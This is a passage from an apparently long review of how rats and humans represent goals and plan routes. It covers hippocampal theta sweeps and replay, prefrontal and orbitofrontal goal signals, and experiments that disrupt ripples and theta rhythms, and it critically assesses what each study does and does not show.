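| Situation | Sampling nearby space | Pointing at a goal | Evaluating options |
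|---|---|---|---|
| Both choice arms are on the rat's right | Sweeps alternate between left and right | Sweeps favour the direction of the goal | Sweeps run towards each arm in turn |
| The food moves to another known place | No change | Sweeps turn towards the new place | Sweeps still cover both options, but their values change |
| The rat learns that one arm is closed | No change | No change, if the goal stays where it was | Sweeps down the closed arm become rarer |
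| There is only one way to go | Alternation continues | Sweeps still favour the goal | Alternation stops |

The result from the corners of the M-shaped maze fits sampling, and the change of goal in the Honeycomb maze fits pointing. For the situation in the first row, Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze, in which both choice arms lie on the same side of the stem. If sweeps still alternated between the arms, a fixed switch between left and right could not explain the alternation. If sweeps did not alternate, and rats also found the F-shaped maze harder than a T-maze, rats might normally use the alternation to choose. But rats could struggle with an F-shaped maze for other reasons, so the sweeps would be more informative than the difficulty.

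Evaluation also requires a signal of how good each represented option is. An experimenter could devalue the food in one arm and record from areas that respond to reward. If the rat is evaluating its options, the reward signal during a sweep down that arm should fall before the rat returns there, and the size of the fall should predict how often the rat avoids the arm.

In Yu and colleagues' model, the hippocampal circuit receives the direction of the goal from elsewhere in the brain, and its sweeps carry information about that destination. They suggest the signal could come from the retrosplenial cortex, which represents important places relative to both the room and the animal, or from the medial prefrontal cortex, whose activity becomes coordinated with hippocampal theta as rats learn what to do at a choice point.

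## Finding the goal in prefrontal cortex

If hippocampal sweeps turn towards a goal because they receive its direction from elsewhere, another part of the brain must represent the goal. The prefrontal cortex is a likely candidate, since damage there can make rats keep working for food they no longer want.

### What has to be ruled out

Suppose a prefrontal cell fires strongly when a rat at the second of ten wells is about to run to the seventh. The cell may represent the seventh well as a destination, but showing this requires a separate comparison to rule out each alternative. The cell may also respond to being at the second well, to a light that indicated where to go, to the run the rat is preparing, or to the drink it expects. The rat might also be running by habit, and the cell might reflect the stored response.

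| Alternative | Comparison | What a goal signal should do |
|---|---|---|
| Present position | Same starting place, different destinations | Differ between destinations |
| Cue | Two cues for one destination, or a remembered goal with no cue | Stay the same for both cues, or appear without one |
| Movement being prepared | Different destinations that begin with the same movement, and one destination reached by different movements | Follow the destination |
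| Expected reward | Equal rewards at different destinations, or different rewards at one destination | Follow the destination |
| Habit | A new destination after only a few runs, or a reward that has lost its value | Change before the rat has practised a new response |

The signal in the medial prefrontal cortex could still reflect habit. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) compared damage to two neighbouring parts of this region. Prelimbic damage made rats insensitive to devaluation, as in the lesion results described earlier, but rats with infralimbic damage stayed sensitive even after extended training. The prelimbic part therefore seems to support goal-directed behaviour, and the infralimbic part seems to support habits.

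### Firing at the goal

Hok, Save and colleagues (2005), in *Coding for spatial goals in the prelimbic/infralimbic area of the rat frontal cortex*, recorded cells in these two areas while rats looked for an unmarked goal in an arena. Waiting at the goal released a food pellet, which landed somewhere else. A substantial proportion of the cells had place fields, and these clustered at the goal. Since the rats did not eat there, the cells were not simply responding to food.

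But the cells fired while the rat was at the goal, so their activity does not show that the rat had the goal in mind when it was elsewhere. The rat also expected a pellet as it waited, which could explain the firing. Hok and colleagues describe the firing as reflecting the "motivational salience" of places, which is a weaker claim than saying it identifies a destination. The clustering is also not unique to prefrontal cells. Poucet and Hok (2017) review experiments in which hippocampal place fields reorganised to represent newly learned goals.

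### The next turn

Place cells on the stem of a T-maze can fire at different rates depending on which way the rat will turn at the top. In *A prefrontal-thalamo-hippocampal circuit for goal-directed spatial navigation*, Ito, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for the source of this difference. The medial prefrontal cortex has no direct connection to the hippocampus, but it connects to the nucleus reuniens, a small region of the thalamus that has strong connections to the hippocampal subregion CA1 but not to CA3.

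The rats alternated between left and right turns. The researchers analysed only the parts of the stem where the rats' speed, head direction and sideways position were the same before left and right turns, to exclude the effects of current position and movement.

| Recording | Cells whose firing on the stem depended on the path |
|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 129 of 338 (38%) |
| Nucleus reuniens | 27 of 64 (42%) |
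| CA1 | 54 of 98 (55%) |
| CA3 | 6 of 34 (18%) |
| CA1 in rats with damage to the reuniens | 7 of 44 (16%) |

The team also used light to suppress the reuniens, which reduced its firing by 63% on average. The share of CA1 cells whose firing depended on the path fell from 72% to 44%, then returned to 72% when the light went off. The place fields did not move, so the reuniens affects how strongly CA1 cells fire on each path without changing where they fire.

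Neither the damage nor the silencing changed the rats' behaviour. Ito and colleagues point out that rats can keep alternating with large hippocampal lesions, so information about the next turn may reach the systems that control movement without passing through the hippocampus. The experiment shows that the reuniens contributes to the hippocampal signal, but not that the rat needs this signal to choose.

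Another difficulty is that, on correct alternation trials, a rat about to turn right has just come from the left, so a cell that seems to predict the next turn may reflect the last one. Error trials separate the two possibilities because the rat repeats its last turn. With equal numbers of correct and error trials, a classifier identified the coming turn from prefrontal activity over the last half of the stem 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the rats had to wait 10 to 15 seconds before entering the stem, it was correct 66% of the time.

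On error trials, the classifier initially decoded the correct arm from the cells' activity, but its accuracy fell to chance as the rat neared the junction. If the cells had represented the wrong arm that the rat was about to choose, accuracy should have fallen well below 50%. Chance accuracy suggests instead that the rat had lost track of where to go. The classifier also could not decode the next turn during the second half of the wait. The rats still chose correctly 89% of the time, so they must have remembered the turn in a form that the classifier could not detect.

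Left and right runs also end in different turns. Matching the rats' movements on the stem rules out turns they have already begun, but not turns they are preparing. A better maze would let rats reach the same goal by turning left from one starting point and right from another.

### The current set of goals

Golipour and colleagues avoided the problem of turns by using a straight track with ten wells. Their rats visited both ends and a middle well in a fixed sequence. The middle well changed for the second block of trials and changed back for the third. Activity in the first block resembled activity in the third more than in the second, which a slow drift in the recordings could not explain.

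At the start of a run, activity in medial prefrontal cortex and the reuniens revealed which set of three wells was in use, but not which well the rat would visit next. This is not a goal signal by the definition used here, because two runs in the same block can have different destinations. It may be closer to a memory of the current task, which a planner would also need. The recordings came from only three rats in each region, so they could have missed a weak signal for the next well.

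Silencing the reuniens again changed hippocampal activity but not behaviour. A decoder using CA1 activity identified the current set of wells with 65.6% accuracy, down from 72.8%, but decoded position as well as before. Before a run to the middle well, CA1 sequences usually covered the stretch up to that well and dropped off sharply beyond it. Silencing weakened this pattern. The rats still ran to the correct wells 86.5% of the time, not significantly different from 89.5% without silencing.

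The effect on individual sequences is less certain. The decoder identified the current set of wells from 60.8% of sequences without silencing and 58.4% with it; chance was about 55%. Only the first figure was significantly above chance, but that does not show that the two figures differ from each other. Even the sequences without silencing may reflect where the rat had recently drunk, as replay in the eight-arm maze seemed to, rather than where it intended to go.

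Golipour and colleagues suggest that this pathway supports mental simulation and matters more in complex environments. Hye A Kim tested this idea in a doctoral dissertation by silencing the reuniens in rats. This impaired their journeys to a remembered goal when a wall blocked the straight path, but not in an open arena. The result is better evidence for a role in planning than a change in hippocampal firing is, because the deficit appeared when the rat had to find a way round. But the wall also makes the task harder in general, so the ideal control would be an equally difficult task without a detour.

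These experiments do not show that the prefrontal cortex sends the goal to the hippocampus. The reuniens carries signals in both directions, and Tuna and Maren (2026), in *The thalamic nucleus reuniens orchestrates prefrontal-hippocampal synchrony in memory, emotion, and disease*, conclude that it coordinates rhythms between the two regions. Silencing it could disrupt that coordination without removing a particular message. *Spatial learning strengthens hippocampal but not prefrontal influence on nucleus reuniens* also suggests that many of the relevant signals may come from the hippocampus.

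### A destination before departure

The clearest goal signal in rats comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, recorded 68 to 328 cells at a time in this region while four rats ran on a track with ten wells. To get water, the rats had to alternate between two of the wells. After at least six correct choices in a row, the water moved to a new pair. Lights under all ten wells signalled the change but not the new location, and the room was nearly dark.

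A decoder could identify the well the rat was leaving until 0.7 seconds before it started to move. It could identify the next well from 1.1 seconds before departure and throughout the journey. The researchers had smoothed the spikes over about a quarter of a second, which is too little to explain such an early signal. Wells that the rat ran past scored much lower than the destination. The activity switched from the start to the goal, whereas a hippocampal sequence would step through neighbouring wells.

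To exclude other explanations, Basu and colleagues calculated five chance levels, one by shuffling the destinations across all trials and the others by shuffling them only among trials with a similar running direction, speed, acceleration or journey length. If the cells reflected only whether the rat would run left or right, a decoder could still beat ordinary chance by ruling out wells on the wrong side. Shuffling among runs in the same direction preserves this advantage, so the real decoder has to do better than direction alone allows. At each moment, the decoder had to beat the highest of the five levels.

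These controls dealt with one variable at a time, so they don't rule out a decoder that combines two. A rat alternating between wells 2 and 7 always goes to 7 from 2, so a decoder that recognised the starting well and the current pair could predict the destination even if no activity represented it. The team did show that a decoder could identify a well from activity on arrival even when it had not been trained on that pair, but the same test on activity before departure would be more relevant.

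Error trials largely answer this objection. If the rat leaves well 2 for well 4 by mistake, the start and the rewarded pair still make well 7 the correct destination. The decoder, trained only on correct trials, identified the rat's mistaken destination at the beginning of these runs as accurately as it identified destinations on correct trials. So the activity reflected where the rat was going, even when it should have gone elsewhere. In the T-maze, by contrast, medial prefrontal activity on error trials had only faded to chance.

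Expected reward is harder to separate from the goal. Both wells in a pair gave water, so a signal for the amount of reward would not differ between them. But the rat presumably expected water wherever it was heading, including on errors, so the activity might represent "water at well 4" rather than well 4 itself. Hok and colleagues had separated the place to go from the place to eat, but had not shown that prefrontal cells identified the goal from a distance. An experiment that did both would be more informative than either study.

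Frequent changes of wells make a fixed habit unlikely, but the rat could still choose a well by its cached value, because that well had recently given a reward. The orbitofrontal cells would then represent a destination that the rat had chosen without planning. The track was also straight, so the rat had no route to work out once it knew which well it wanted.

### How the signal lasts

Individual orbitofrontal cells changed their firing a great deal during each journey, but activity for different destinations stayed distinct, so it still indicated the destination.

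Basu and colleagues tested whether activity at departure was enough to predict what followed. They first extracted the part of the activity that distinguished the wells, then fitted a rule for how it changed:

x(t) = x(t − 1) + x(t − 1)A

Here x(t) lists the cells' activity at time t, and the matrix A describes how each cell's activity affects the next change in every cell. The rule was the same for every destination, though the researchers refitted it for each half-second. Starting from the activity when the rat set off, they applied the rule repeatedly to simulate the next 2.5 seconds. A decoder could still read the destination from the simulated activity, including the wrong destination on error trials.

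This suggests that the rat does not have to keep choosing its goal as it runs. The signal can continue, at least in part, from its state at departure without new information from each place along the way. Extracting the goal-related activity beforehand makes the simulation look cleaner than the raw recordings would.

### Disturbing the signal

The researchers then altered orbitofrontal activity in three more rats. They used a light-sensitive protein to make cells fire in response to laser pulses set at a strength that did not affect the rats' movement. Errors rose as soon as the 40 seconds of pulses began and gradually subsided after they ended. Reducing orbitofrontal activity with a drug-based method also increased errors.

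A shorter disturbance, six seconds of pulses, caused more errors when it began as the rat set off, while the goal signal was forming, than when it began as the rat started to lick at a well. The rats largely recovered by the next trial, so they had not forgotten the task.

The orbitofrontal cortex therefore contributes to reaching the correct well, unlike the reuniens signal in a similar task. But the pulses disturbed activity in general, which could cause errors by impairing attention or the memory of recent rewards, even if the cells' goal pattern had no special role. A more specific test would replace the pattern for well 7 with the one for well 4 and check whether the rat then ran to well 4.

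### When replay reaches the prefrontal cortex

A goal signal could help explain how a brain uses hippocampal replay. The hippocampus might represent several possible paths, and the prefrontal cortex might respond differently to the one that leads to the goal.

Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019) found such a pattern in rats learning to alternate on a W-shaped track. The two regions were better coordinated during replay of the path the rat had just taken or the one it took next. As the rats learned, forward replay became better at predicting their next path, while reverse replay became less closely tied to the path they had just taken.

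This is consistent with one region generating possible paths and the other selecting among them, but also with the rat having already chosen. In that case, prefrontal cells for the chosen path may already be active, so a hippocampal replay of that path would coincide with their activity more often. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to show that the coordination came before any other sign of the decision, then disrupt it without disrupting replay.

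The prefrontal cortex can also produce replay. Kaefer, Nardin and colleagues (2020) recorded from rats on a plus-shaped maze as they switched between rules for finding food. Medial prefrontal cells represented how far the rat had gone from start to goal, and their activity was similar on different arms. During pauses, these cells fired in sequences that traced this progress from start to goal. More prefrontal replay was associated with better rule switching, and more hippocampal replay with worse. Replay in the two regions occurred largely independently.

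That independence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the prefrontal cortex always reads out what the hippocampus replays. But the tasks differed, since the rat had to remember its last path on the W-shaped track and discover which rule applied on the plus-shaped maze. Rats struggling with a new rule may have replayed more places because they were uncertain, in which case hippocampal replay would be linked to poor performance without causing the errors. A prefrontal sequence that means "from start to goal" on any arm might help the rat rehearse a rule, but it cannot specify which arm to take, so that information would have to come from elsewhere.

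### Several goals at once

Many plans involve more than one destination. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) trained mice to visit four goals in a repeating order, A, B, C, D and back to A. The mice learned many such sequences in the same maze, each with the goals in different places. After enough practice, they could take an efficient path from D to A on their first time through a new sequence. They had never run from D to A for reward in that sequence, so they must have learned that these sequences repeat.

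Most cells in the medial frontal cortex tracked progress towards the next goal, stretching or compressing their firing to fit the distance. One cell might fire halfway through every journey, whether the journey took two steps or six. Its firing would indicate the stage of the journey but not the destination.

Some cells were more specific, firing at a fixed stage of the loop after the mouse had visited a particular place. For example, one cell might fire two goals after the mouse had been at the north-west corner, whatever it was doing there. Cells with different delays fire in turn, carrying a record of each visit around the loop. When the record returns to its starting point, it indicates that the mouse is due back at that place. Together, the cells therefore represent the whole sequence of future steps at once, and the next step becomes active at the right time.

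In a repeating loop, however, the next steps are the same as earlier ones, so a mouse that has completed one lap can do the next from memory, without comparing possible routes. The efficient first return to A is harder to explain this way, because it required the mouse to apply a known structure to new locations. The cells show how a brain might hold a plan of several steps, but not how it would work one out.

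### Inferring a whole path

Jensen and colleagues have proposed how similar cells could work out a plan, in a model they call a spacetime attractor (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, *A new theory of planning*, 2025). An attractor is a pattern that a network tends to settle into. For instance, the visual system can fill in the hidden part of an object because its cells favour combinations that belong together. In the theory, the prefrontal cortex fills in the future in the same way.

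In a small example maze, a start box, S, opens onto a left arm, L, and a right arm, R. The left arm leads to place G and the right arm to place D. The model has a separate group of cells for each place at each time, so "L in one step" and "L in two steps" are different groups. The following numbers are invented to show how the model could choose a path.

1. The rat's current position activates "S now". Its goal activates "G in two steps".
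2. Groups that form part of a possible path excite one another. "L in one step" receives one unit from "S now" and another from "G in two steps", a total of two. "R in one step" receives only the unit from "S now", because the right arm does not lead to G.
3. Groups for different places at the same time inhibit one another, since the rat cannot be in both. If each group loses half of its rival's input, L falls to 1.5 and R falls to zero.
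4. The network settles with "S now", "L in one step" and "G in two steps" all active together. The rat takes the first step, to L.

On a longer path, activity spreads from both the start and the goal over several rounds until the activity of the groups in between is consistent. If the rat's goal changes to D, the same connections make R win. The rat does not have to practise the new path or step through each option in turn.

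This would count as planning as defined here, because the connections contain a model of which places follow which. It also avoids listing every route, since representing ten future steps in a maze with 100 places takes 1,000 groups, however many routes there are. Unlike the successor representation, which adds all future times together, the spacetime attractor keeps each step separate and selects a path for the current goal.

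A barrier is a harder test than a new goal. If the way from L to G closes, the connection between those groups still supports the blocked path. Before its first choice, the rat would need to weaken that connection or use some other input to suppress it. An account of planning by inference has to explain this update as well as the inference that follows.

The team trained a recurrent neural network, in which units feed activity back to one another, on planning tasks where conditions changed. It learned a solution that matched the theory in its representations, connections and the way its activity developed. Training can therefore produce the proposed mechanism, but this doesn't show that brains use it. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre says the next step is to test predictions in real brains. One prediction is that cells representing parts of the same possible future should excite one another,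 while cells representing incompatible futures inhibit one another.

If the theory is right, a planner need not produce a hippocampal sequence before every choice. Better evidence of planning would be prefrontal activity that represents several future steps at once, on a route the animal has never run. The recordings from mice on repeating loops are encouraging, but they do not test this for most of the loop.

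### Goals and imagined arrangements in people

Researchers can give human participants a destination without weeks of training. Brown, Carr and colleagues (2016), in *Prospective representation of navigational goals in the human hippocampus*, taught 17 people the positions of five places in a virtual circular environment. The next day, the participants lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. On each trial, they saw an abstract picture representing one of the places, planned the shortest route there and then travelled it.

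A classifier identified the future destination from hippocampal activity during planning 29.4% of the time. Guessing among the five places would be right about 20% of the time. The hippocampus also carried information about the current location, which is never the destination. Ruling out that location would raise chance to 25% at most, so knowledge of the starting point cannot fully explain the result.

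The signal could instead have come from the picture used to indicate the destination. Brown and colleagues used two pictures for each place, and neither was visible there on the second day. They also found that activity during planning resembled activity on arrival at the same goal. This makes it less likely that the classifier was detecting only the pictures.

When the classifier was wrong, its output was most often the place between the start and the goal. This suggests that people were thinking about the route as well as the destination. But fMRI is too slow to show whether they imagined the places in order, and a mixture of activity for the start and the goal might resemble activity for a place between them.

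A search across the brain found information about the destination in the orbitofrontal cortex, which fits the recordings from rats. In the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, overall activity rose when the hippocampal goal signal was stronger, but the evidence that this region itself represented the destination was weak. The participants made almost no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a poor goal signal led to a wrong turn. *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions*, however, reports that the more closely activity in the hippocampus and part of the medial prefrontal cortex rose and fell together as people formed a plan, the better they later performed.

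Researchers have also used puzzles to study planning beyond navigation. In *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* (Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues, 2023), people had to work out how a set of elements fitted together to make a larger shape. MEG recordings contained sequences that joined elements into possible arrangements. As people solved a puzzle, the sequences moved from predictable elements to uncertain ones and gradually converged on the correct arrangement. A fixed memory of an earlier experience would not easily explain this change.

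*Human hippocampal ripples coordinate planning sequences and compositional representations in neocortex* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 people with epilepsy as they solved similar building puzzles. These electrodes can record ripples directly, which is much harder from outside the head. Around the time of hippocampal ripples, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex shifted towards representing the arrangement the person was inferring. Replay was strongest during ripples, was closely coordinated with medial prefrontal activity, and predicted how efficiently people solved the puzzles.

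This is some of the strongest evidence that people use replay while working something out, because the solution was a new combination rather than a path they had already travelled. It is less direct evidence about choosing an action, since people can infer how blocks fit together without comparing the results of several possible moves. Epileptic activity can also resemble ripples, so the result depends on how well the researchers separated the two. Nobody changed the ripples or the arrangements they represented, so progress on the puzzle could have caused the replay rather than resulted from it.

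## Disrupting the activity to see whether choice changes

A rat's memory of a goal could drive both its replay and its choice, so recordings alone cannot show that the choice depends on the replay. To test this, researchers have to disrupt the replay and see whether the rat's choice changes.

If rats choose badly without ripples, then ripples, or something that follows from them, are necessary for choosing well. If adding activity changes a choice, that activity is sufficient to change it, at least in an otherwise normal brain. A claim of planning also needs specificity, meaning that removing sequences for the left path should affect the choice differently from removing sequences for the right path. Most experiments have tested only whether the activity is necessary.

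### Cutting a ripple short

A ripple lasts about a tenth of a second, so a computer has to detect it and respond before it ends. Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, filtered the signals from five or six tetrodes to keep frequencies between 100 and 400 Hz. For each tetrode, their system kept a running estimate of the signal's strength:

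v ← v + g(|x| − v)

Here x is the latest filtered voltage, v is the estimated strength, and g sets how quickly v follows the signal. The value of g is 0.2 while the signal is weakening and increases while the signal is growing, so v climbs quickly at the start of a ripple. The system responded when v passed a threshold, set four to six standard deviations above average, on at least two tetrodes. It did not respond when the rat was running fast.

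The response was a 0.2-millisecond electrical pulse to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres connecting the left and right hippocampi. Jadhav and colleagues explain that the pulse makes many hippocampal cells fire at once, and inhibition then silences them. They gave each rat the weakest current that silenced CA1 for about 100 milliseconds. Ripples stopped within 25 milliseconds of starting.

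Pulses could harm performance for reasons unrelated to ripples, so a control group had the same electrodes and detection system, but with each pulse delayed by 150 to 200 milliseconds. These rats kept the activity in their ripples and lost a similar period of activity just afterwards. If only the immediate pulses impair performance, the cause cannot be electrical stimulation in general.

The method does not remove all replay. A sequence that crosses a metre in 100 milliseconds has covered 25 cm by the time stimulation stops the ripple, which may be enough to show which arm it was entering. Some ripples are too weak to trigger stimulation, and some replay occurs with no ripple at all. In their later study, Widloski and Foster found that ripples accompanied replay only when it passed through certain parts of the arena, regardless of where the rat was. Stimulation triggered by ripples may therefore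 remove replay of some places and spare replay of others, without the experimenter choosing which.

The delayed pulse does not control for everything either. In *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012) taught rabbits to blink in response to a signal that ended before a puff of air arrived. Between trials they showed the rabbits a bright light, and learning was particularly poor when the light came just after a ripple. The light left the ripple intact but set off a theta-like rhythm. The moments after a ripple may therefore matter as much as the ripple, and an immediate pulse disturbs both.

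### Disruption during sleep

The first experiments of this kind interrupted ripples while rats were resting. Girardeau, Benchenane and colleagues (2009), in *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory*, put chocolate cereal in the same three arms of an eight-arm maze every day. After three trials, each rat spent an hour asleep or resting in a flowerpot, where it received pulses either during ripples or outside them. The rats whose ripples were interrupted performed worse in the maze than those that received pulses outside ripples.

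*Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (Ego-Stengel and Wilson, 2010) used each rat as its own control. Every day the rats trained on two identical tasks and rested for an hour after each. Ego-Stengel and Wilson disrupted ripples during the rest after only one of the tasks, and the rats learned the other task significantly faster. The stimulation did not change how the rats divided their time between sleeping and waking, so lost sleep is an unlikely explanation.

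A rat in a flowerpot away from the maze has no maze arm to choose, so its ripples must have helped by changing what it remembered or had learned by the time it returned. Ripples in a waking rat could help in the same way.

Later work narrowed down which memories depend on these ripples. van de Ven, Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Offline Reactivation Consolidates Recently Formed Cell Assembly Patterns during Sharp Wave-Ripples*, identified groups of cells that repeatedly fired together as mice explored. Disrupting ripples during rest made the groups for a new place less likely to reappear when the mouse went back, but did not affect the groups for a familiar place. In the new place, only the groups that had strengthened gradually during exploration depended on the ripples. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into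 schema* reports a related effect in four rats that were already experienced at learning a set of associations. Such rats learn new associations of the same kind unusually fast, and disrupting their ripples after learning interfered with this faster learning.

### Disruption while the rat is awake

Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples as rats learned the same alternation task on a W-shaped track that Singer and colleagues used. Only trips out of the centre arm required a rat to remember which outer arm it had visited last. Six rats received pulses during ripples, four received delayed pulses and four had no implants. All the rats ran two 15-minute sessions a day for eight days.

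Rats whose ripples were disrupted made more errors on the way out. All six learned more slowly than any of the eight controls, and all six were still performing worse on the last two days. If the pulses had no effect, the chance of these six being the worst would be 1 in 3,003, since there are 3,003 ways to pick six rats out of 14. One of the six never reached the criterion for learning the task. The groups did not differ on trips back to the centre.

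The rats also seem to have kept their map of the track and the replay that follows experience. Their place fields were as stable from one session to the next as those of rats with delayed pulses (average correlations of 0.80 and 0.81), and cells that had fired together on the track still did so during ripples in later rest.

Poor learning of the alternation rule could explain these errors without any role for ripples in individual choices. To address this, the researchers began disrupting ripples on day nine in three rats from the delayed-pulse group, which had already trained for eight days. Their performance declined. Since these rats had learned the rule, the decline is the study's best evidence that ripples help an animal apply what it knows, though it comes from only three rats over two days.

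More recently, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) found no such effect in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*. Their rats had to learn new locations again and again, and disrupting ripples while the rats were awake did not make them worse at it. If replay plans the way to a newly learned goal, or if awake ripples store the memory of its location for the next few minutes, the disruption should have impaired their learning.

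Enough replay may have escaped the pulses to guide the rats' choices, or the rats might have relied on theta sweeps or on a remembered goal that needed no planning. Even so, the two experiments are hard to reconcile if awake ripples support spatial choices in general. One difference is that rats on the W-shaped track have to combine a fixed rule with a memory of the last trip, and perhaps only part of this needs ripples.

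Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) instead used light to prolong natural ripples while rats learned a maze task that required alternation, and the rats' performance improved. Extending a ripple brought in more cells, and the sequence already under way influenced which ones. Ripples induced at random times contained little information about the maze and did not improve performance.

Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that long ripples matter because they replay large parts of planned routes. But the cells that joined the extended ripples represented either arm of the maze, and the experimenters did not control which. The rats may have chosen better because they foresaw more of the correct route, remembered the last trip better, or learned the rule faster.

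### Why the errors do not identify a path

Suppose that a rat on the W-shaped track remembers its last outer arm on a fraction m of trials and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on the way out is then

m + (1 − m)/2

If losing ripples reduces the rat's m from 0.8 to 0.4, its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The formula and the fall in accuracy would be the same if the rat's memory were perfect but it also had to replay both paths and compare them, and managed this on a fraction m of trials. Trips back to the centre are unaffected in both cases, because they require neither a memory of the last arm nor a comparison.

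Jadhav and colleagues interpret their result mainly as an impairment of spatial working memory, the ability to hold on to recent information and act on it. They suggest that replay may supply other brain areas with information about both past locations and future options. Their experiment cannot separate these two roles, because the pulses removed replay of every path, forward or reverse.

The timing of the pulses adds to the difficulty. The disruption continued throughout each session, and ripples are common when a rat is drinking, so many pulses must have come at the outer wells, just after the trip that the rat would soon need to remember. Researchers could disrupt ripples only at the outer wells in some sessions and only at the centre well in others. If the errors arise mainly because the rat fails to store its last trip, pulses at the outer wells should cause most of them. Pulses at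 the centre well should cause more errors if the rat compares paths just before leaving, although they could also stop it from recalling where it had been.

Ripples may also maintain the hippocampal map. Roux and colleagues (2017) silenced some CA1 cells in mice during ripples at newly learned goals. The place fields of these cells moved, while those of cells left alone, or silenced at other times, mostly stayed where they were. A mouse with an altered map might take a wrong turn later even if replay has no part in choosing. Jadhav and colleagues found no such instability, so this is a less likely explanation of their results, but any experiment that disrupts ripples has to check for it.

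### Disrupting theta sweeps

Joshi and colleagues, in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, recently disrupted theta sweeps in rats while leaving replay intact. They stimulated cells in the medial septum, a region that helps to set the theta rhythm, with light timed to one phase of each theta cycle, and only while the rats were running. This weakened theta and disrupted the fine timing of place-cell firing, but did not detectably change the place fields.

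On the W-shaped track, four rats with this disruption performed much worse than eight controls on trips out of the centre arm. The controls tended to avoid the outer arm they had just visited, whereas the disrupted rats returned to it at chance level. The groups did not differ significantly on trips back to the centre (p = 0.126), but a moderate difference could go undetected with so few rats. During pauses, the two groups had similar ripple rates and lengths, and a similar share of their ripples contained continuous sequences.

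Normal replay was therefore not enough to produce good choices in these rats. They also still had some activity representing places ahead. Near the junction, the decoded position reached as far from the rat as it did in controls, but no longer in a regular rhythm. The rats also lingered near the junction on the way out, as they might if they were unsure where to go.

The pattern of errors closely resembles the pattern after ripple disruption. The hippocampus may need both signals to solve the task, or any disturbance of the hippocampus may impair trips out of the centre arm first, since they are harder and depend on recent memory. A reviewer suggested that the rats had a working-memory deficit rather than a learning deficit, and the behavioural results do not rule that out.

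Joshi and colleagues had planned a comparison within each session, with the light on for the first and last thirds and off in between. If sweeps guide each choice, rats should choose better as soon as sweeps return. But neither the sweeps nor good performance returned when the light went off. The researchers suggest that losing sweeps during the first experience of a place has lasting effects. In the revised paper, they also reported that theta itself had not fully recovered on this track, and the reviewer pointed out that the disruption may have outlasted the light. Under either explanation, the middle period cannot serve as a normal baseline.

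Some evidence suggests that theta matters more for storing information than for using it. *Precisely timed theta oscillations are selectively required during the encoding phase* (2021) describes an experiment that used light to drive the theta rhythm of mice. As the title indicates, the timing mattered while the mice were storing a memory. If the same is true on the W-shaped track, the rats could have made errors at the junction because they had poorly stored which arm they visited on the previous trip.

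### Intervening in the prefrontal cortex

If the prefrontal cortex selects among the paths that the hippocampus represents, it should be possible to disrupt the selection without disrupting the ripples. Den Bakker and colleagues (2023) silenced the medial prefrontal cortex immediately after ripples as rats learned a series of alternation rules on a three-arm maze. The rats chose correctly less often, and persisted more with choices that no longer worked, than they did when the silencing came after a random delay.

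This suggests that a ripple's effect depends partly on how other areas respond to it, which would fit the results from rabbits. The delayed condition also rules out a general effect of prefrontal silencing, an advantage over the orbitofrontal pulses in the previous section. But the rats had to work out a new rule, and the intervention followed every ripple, whichever arm it represented. It may therefore have impaired learning from replayed outcomes rather than the choice of a replayed path.

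Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) tested the reverse influence, of the prefrontal cortex on the hippocampus, by using a drug-based method to disrupt the medial prefrontal cortex of rats on a circuit of feeding sites. At each site, a tone indicated how long the food would take, and the rat decided whether to wait. With the cortex disrupted, the rats paused to look back and forth less often. Their hippocampal sweeps became fewer and less orderly, and the first part of each sweep, near the rat, was disrupted more than the part representing places ahead.

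The prefrontal cortex may therefore help start sweeps when a rat is deliberating. However, the rats also behaved differently, and a rat that seldom stops to look around may produce fewer orderly sweeps for that reason alone. To show that the lost sweeps affected decisions, an experimenter would have to restore them while the prefrontal cortex was still impaired.

### Removing replay of one environment

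In 2018 Ólafsdóttir and colleagues called for tools that could identify and disturb particular patterns of hippocampal activity. *Assembly-specific disruption of hippocampal replay leads to selective memory deficit* (Gridchyn, Schönenberger and colleagues, 2020) comes closest so far to a content-specific intervention on replay. The team trained rats to find goals at fixed places in two environments. While the rats slept afterwards, a computer decoded which environment the cells were representing and disrupted replay of only one.

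When the rats went back, they had trouble remembering the goals in that environment but not in the other. Each rat held both memories through the same sleep, so poor sleep or a general effect of the stimulation cannot explain why only one was impaired. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the content of replay matters than any study that disrupts every ripple.

In his thesis on the same work, Gridchyn (2018) reports that the place map of the target environment had changed more since learning than the map of the other environment, but that the original map returned when the rats relearned the goals. The thesis links the findings to memory consolidation. The senior researcher, Jozsef Csicsvari, instead argues in an account published by the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) that the memory was already stored but the rat could not activate it, so replay is needed to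 select the right memory at recall.

Both interpretations concern memory. The disruption took place during sleep, long before any choice, so it cannot show that a rat uses replay when deciding where to go. If Csicsvari is right, experiments on planning are also harder to interpret. A rat that takes a wrong turn after a particular replay is disrupted may have failed to recall the relevant map, before it could compare any paths.

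Two paths in one maze are also harder for a decoder to separate than two environments, which it can often tell apart from overall activity alone. Paths to the left and right arms share a starting place and perhaps a long stem. If a sequence begins at the rat's location, the decoder may be unable to detect its direction until the sequence reaches the junction, when less of it is left to interrupt.

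### Activating chosen place cells

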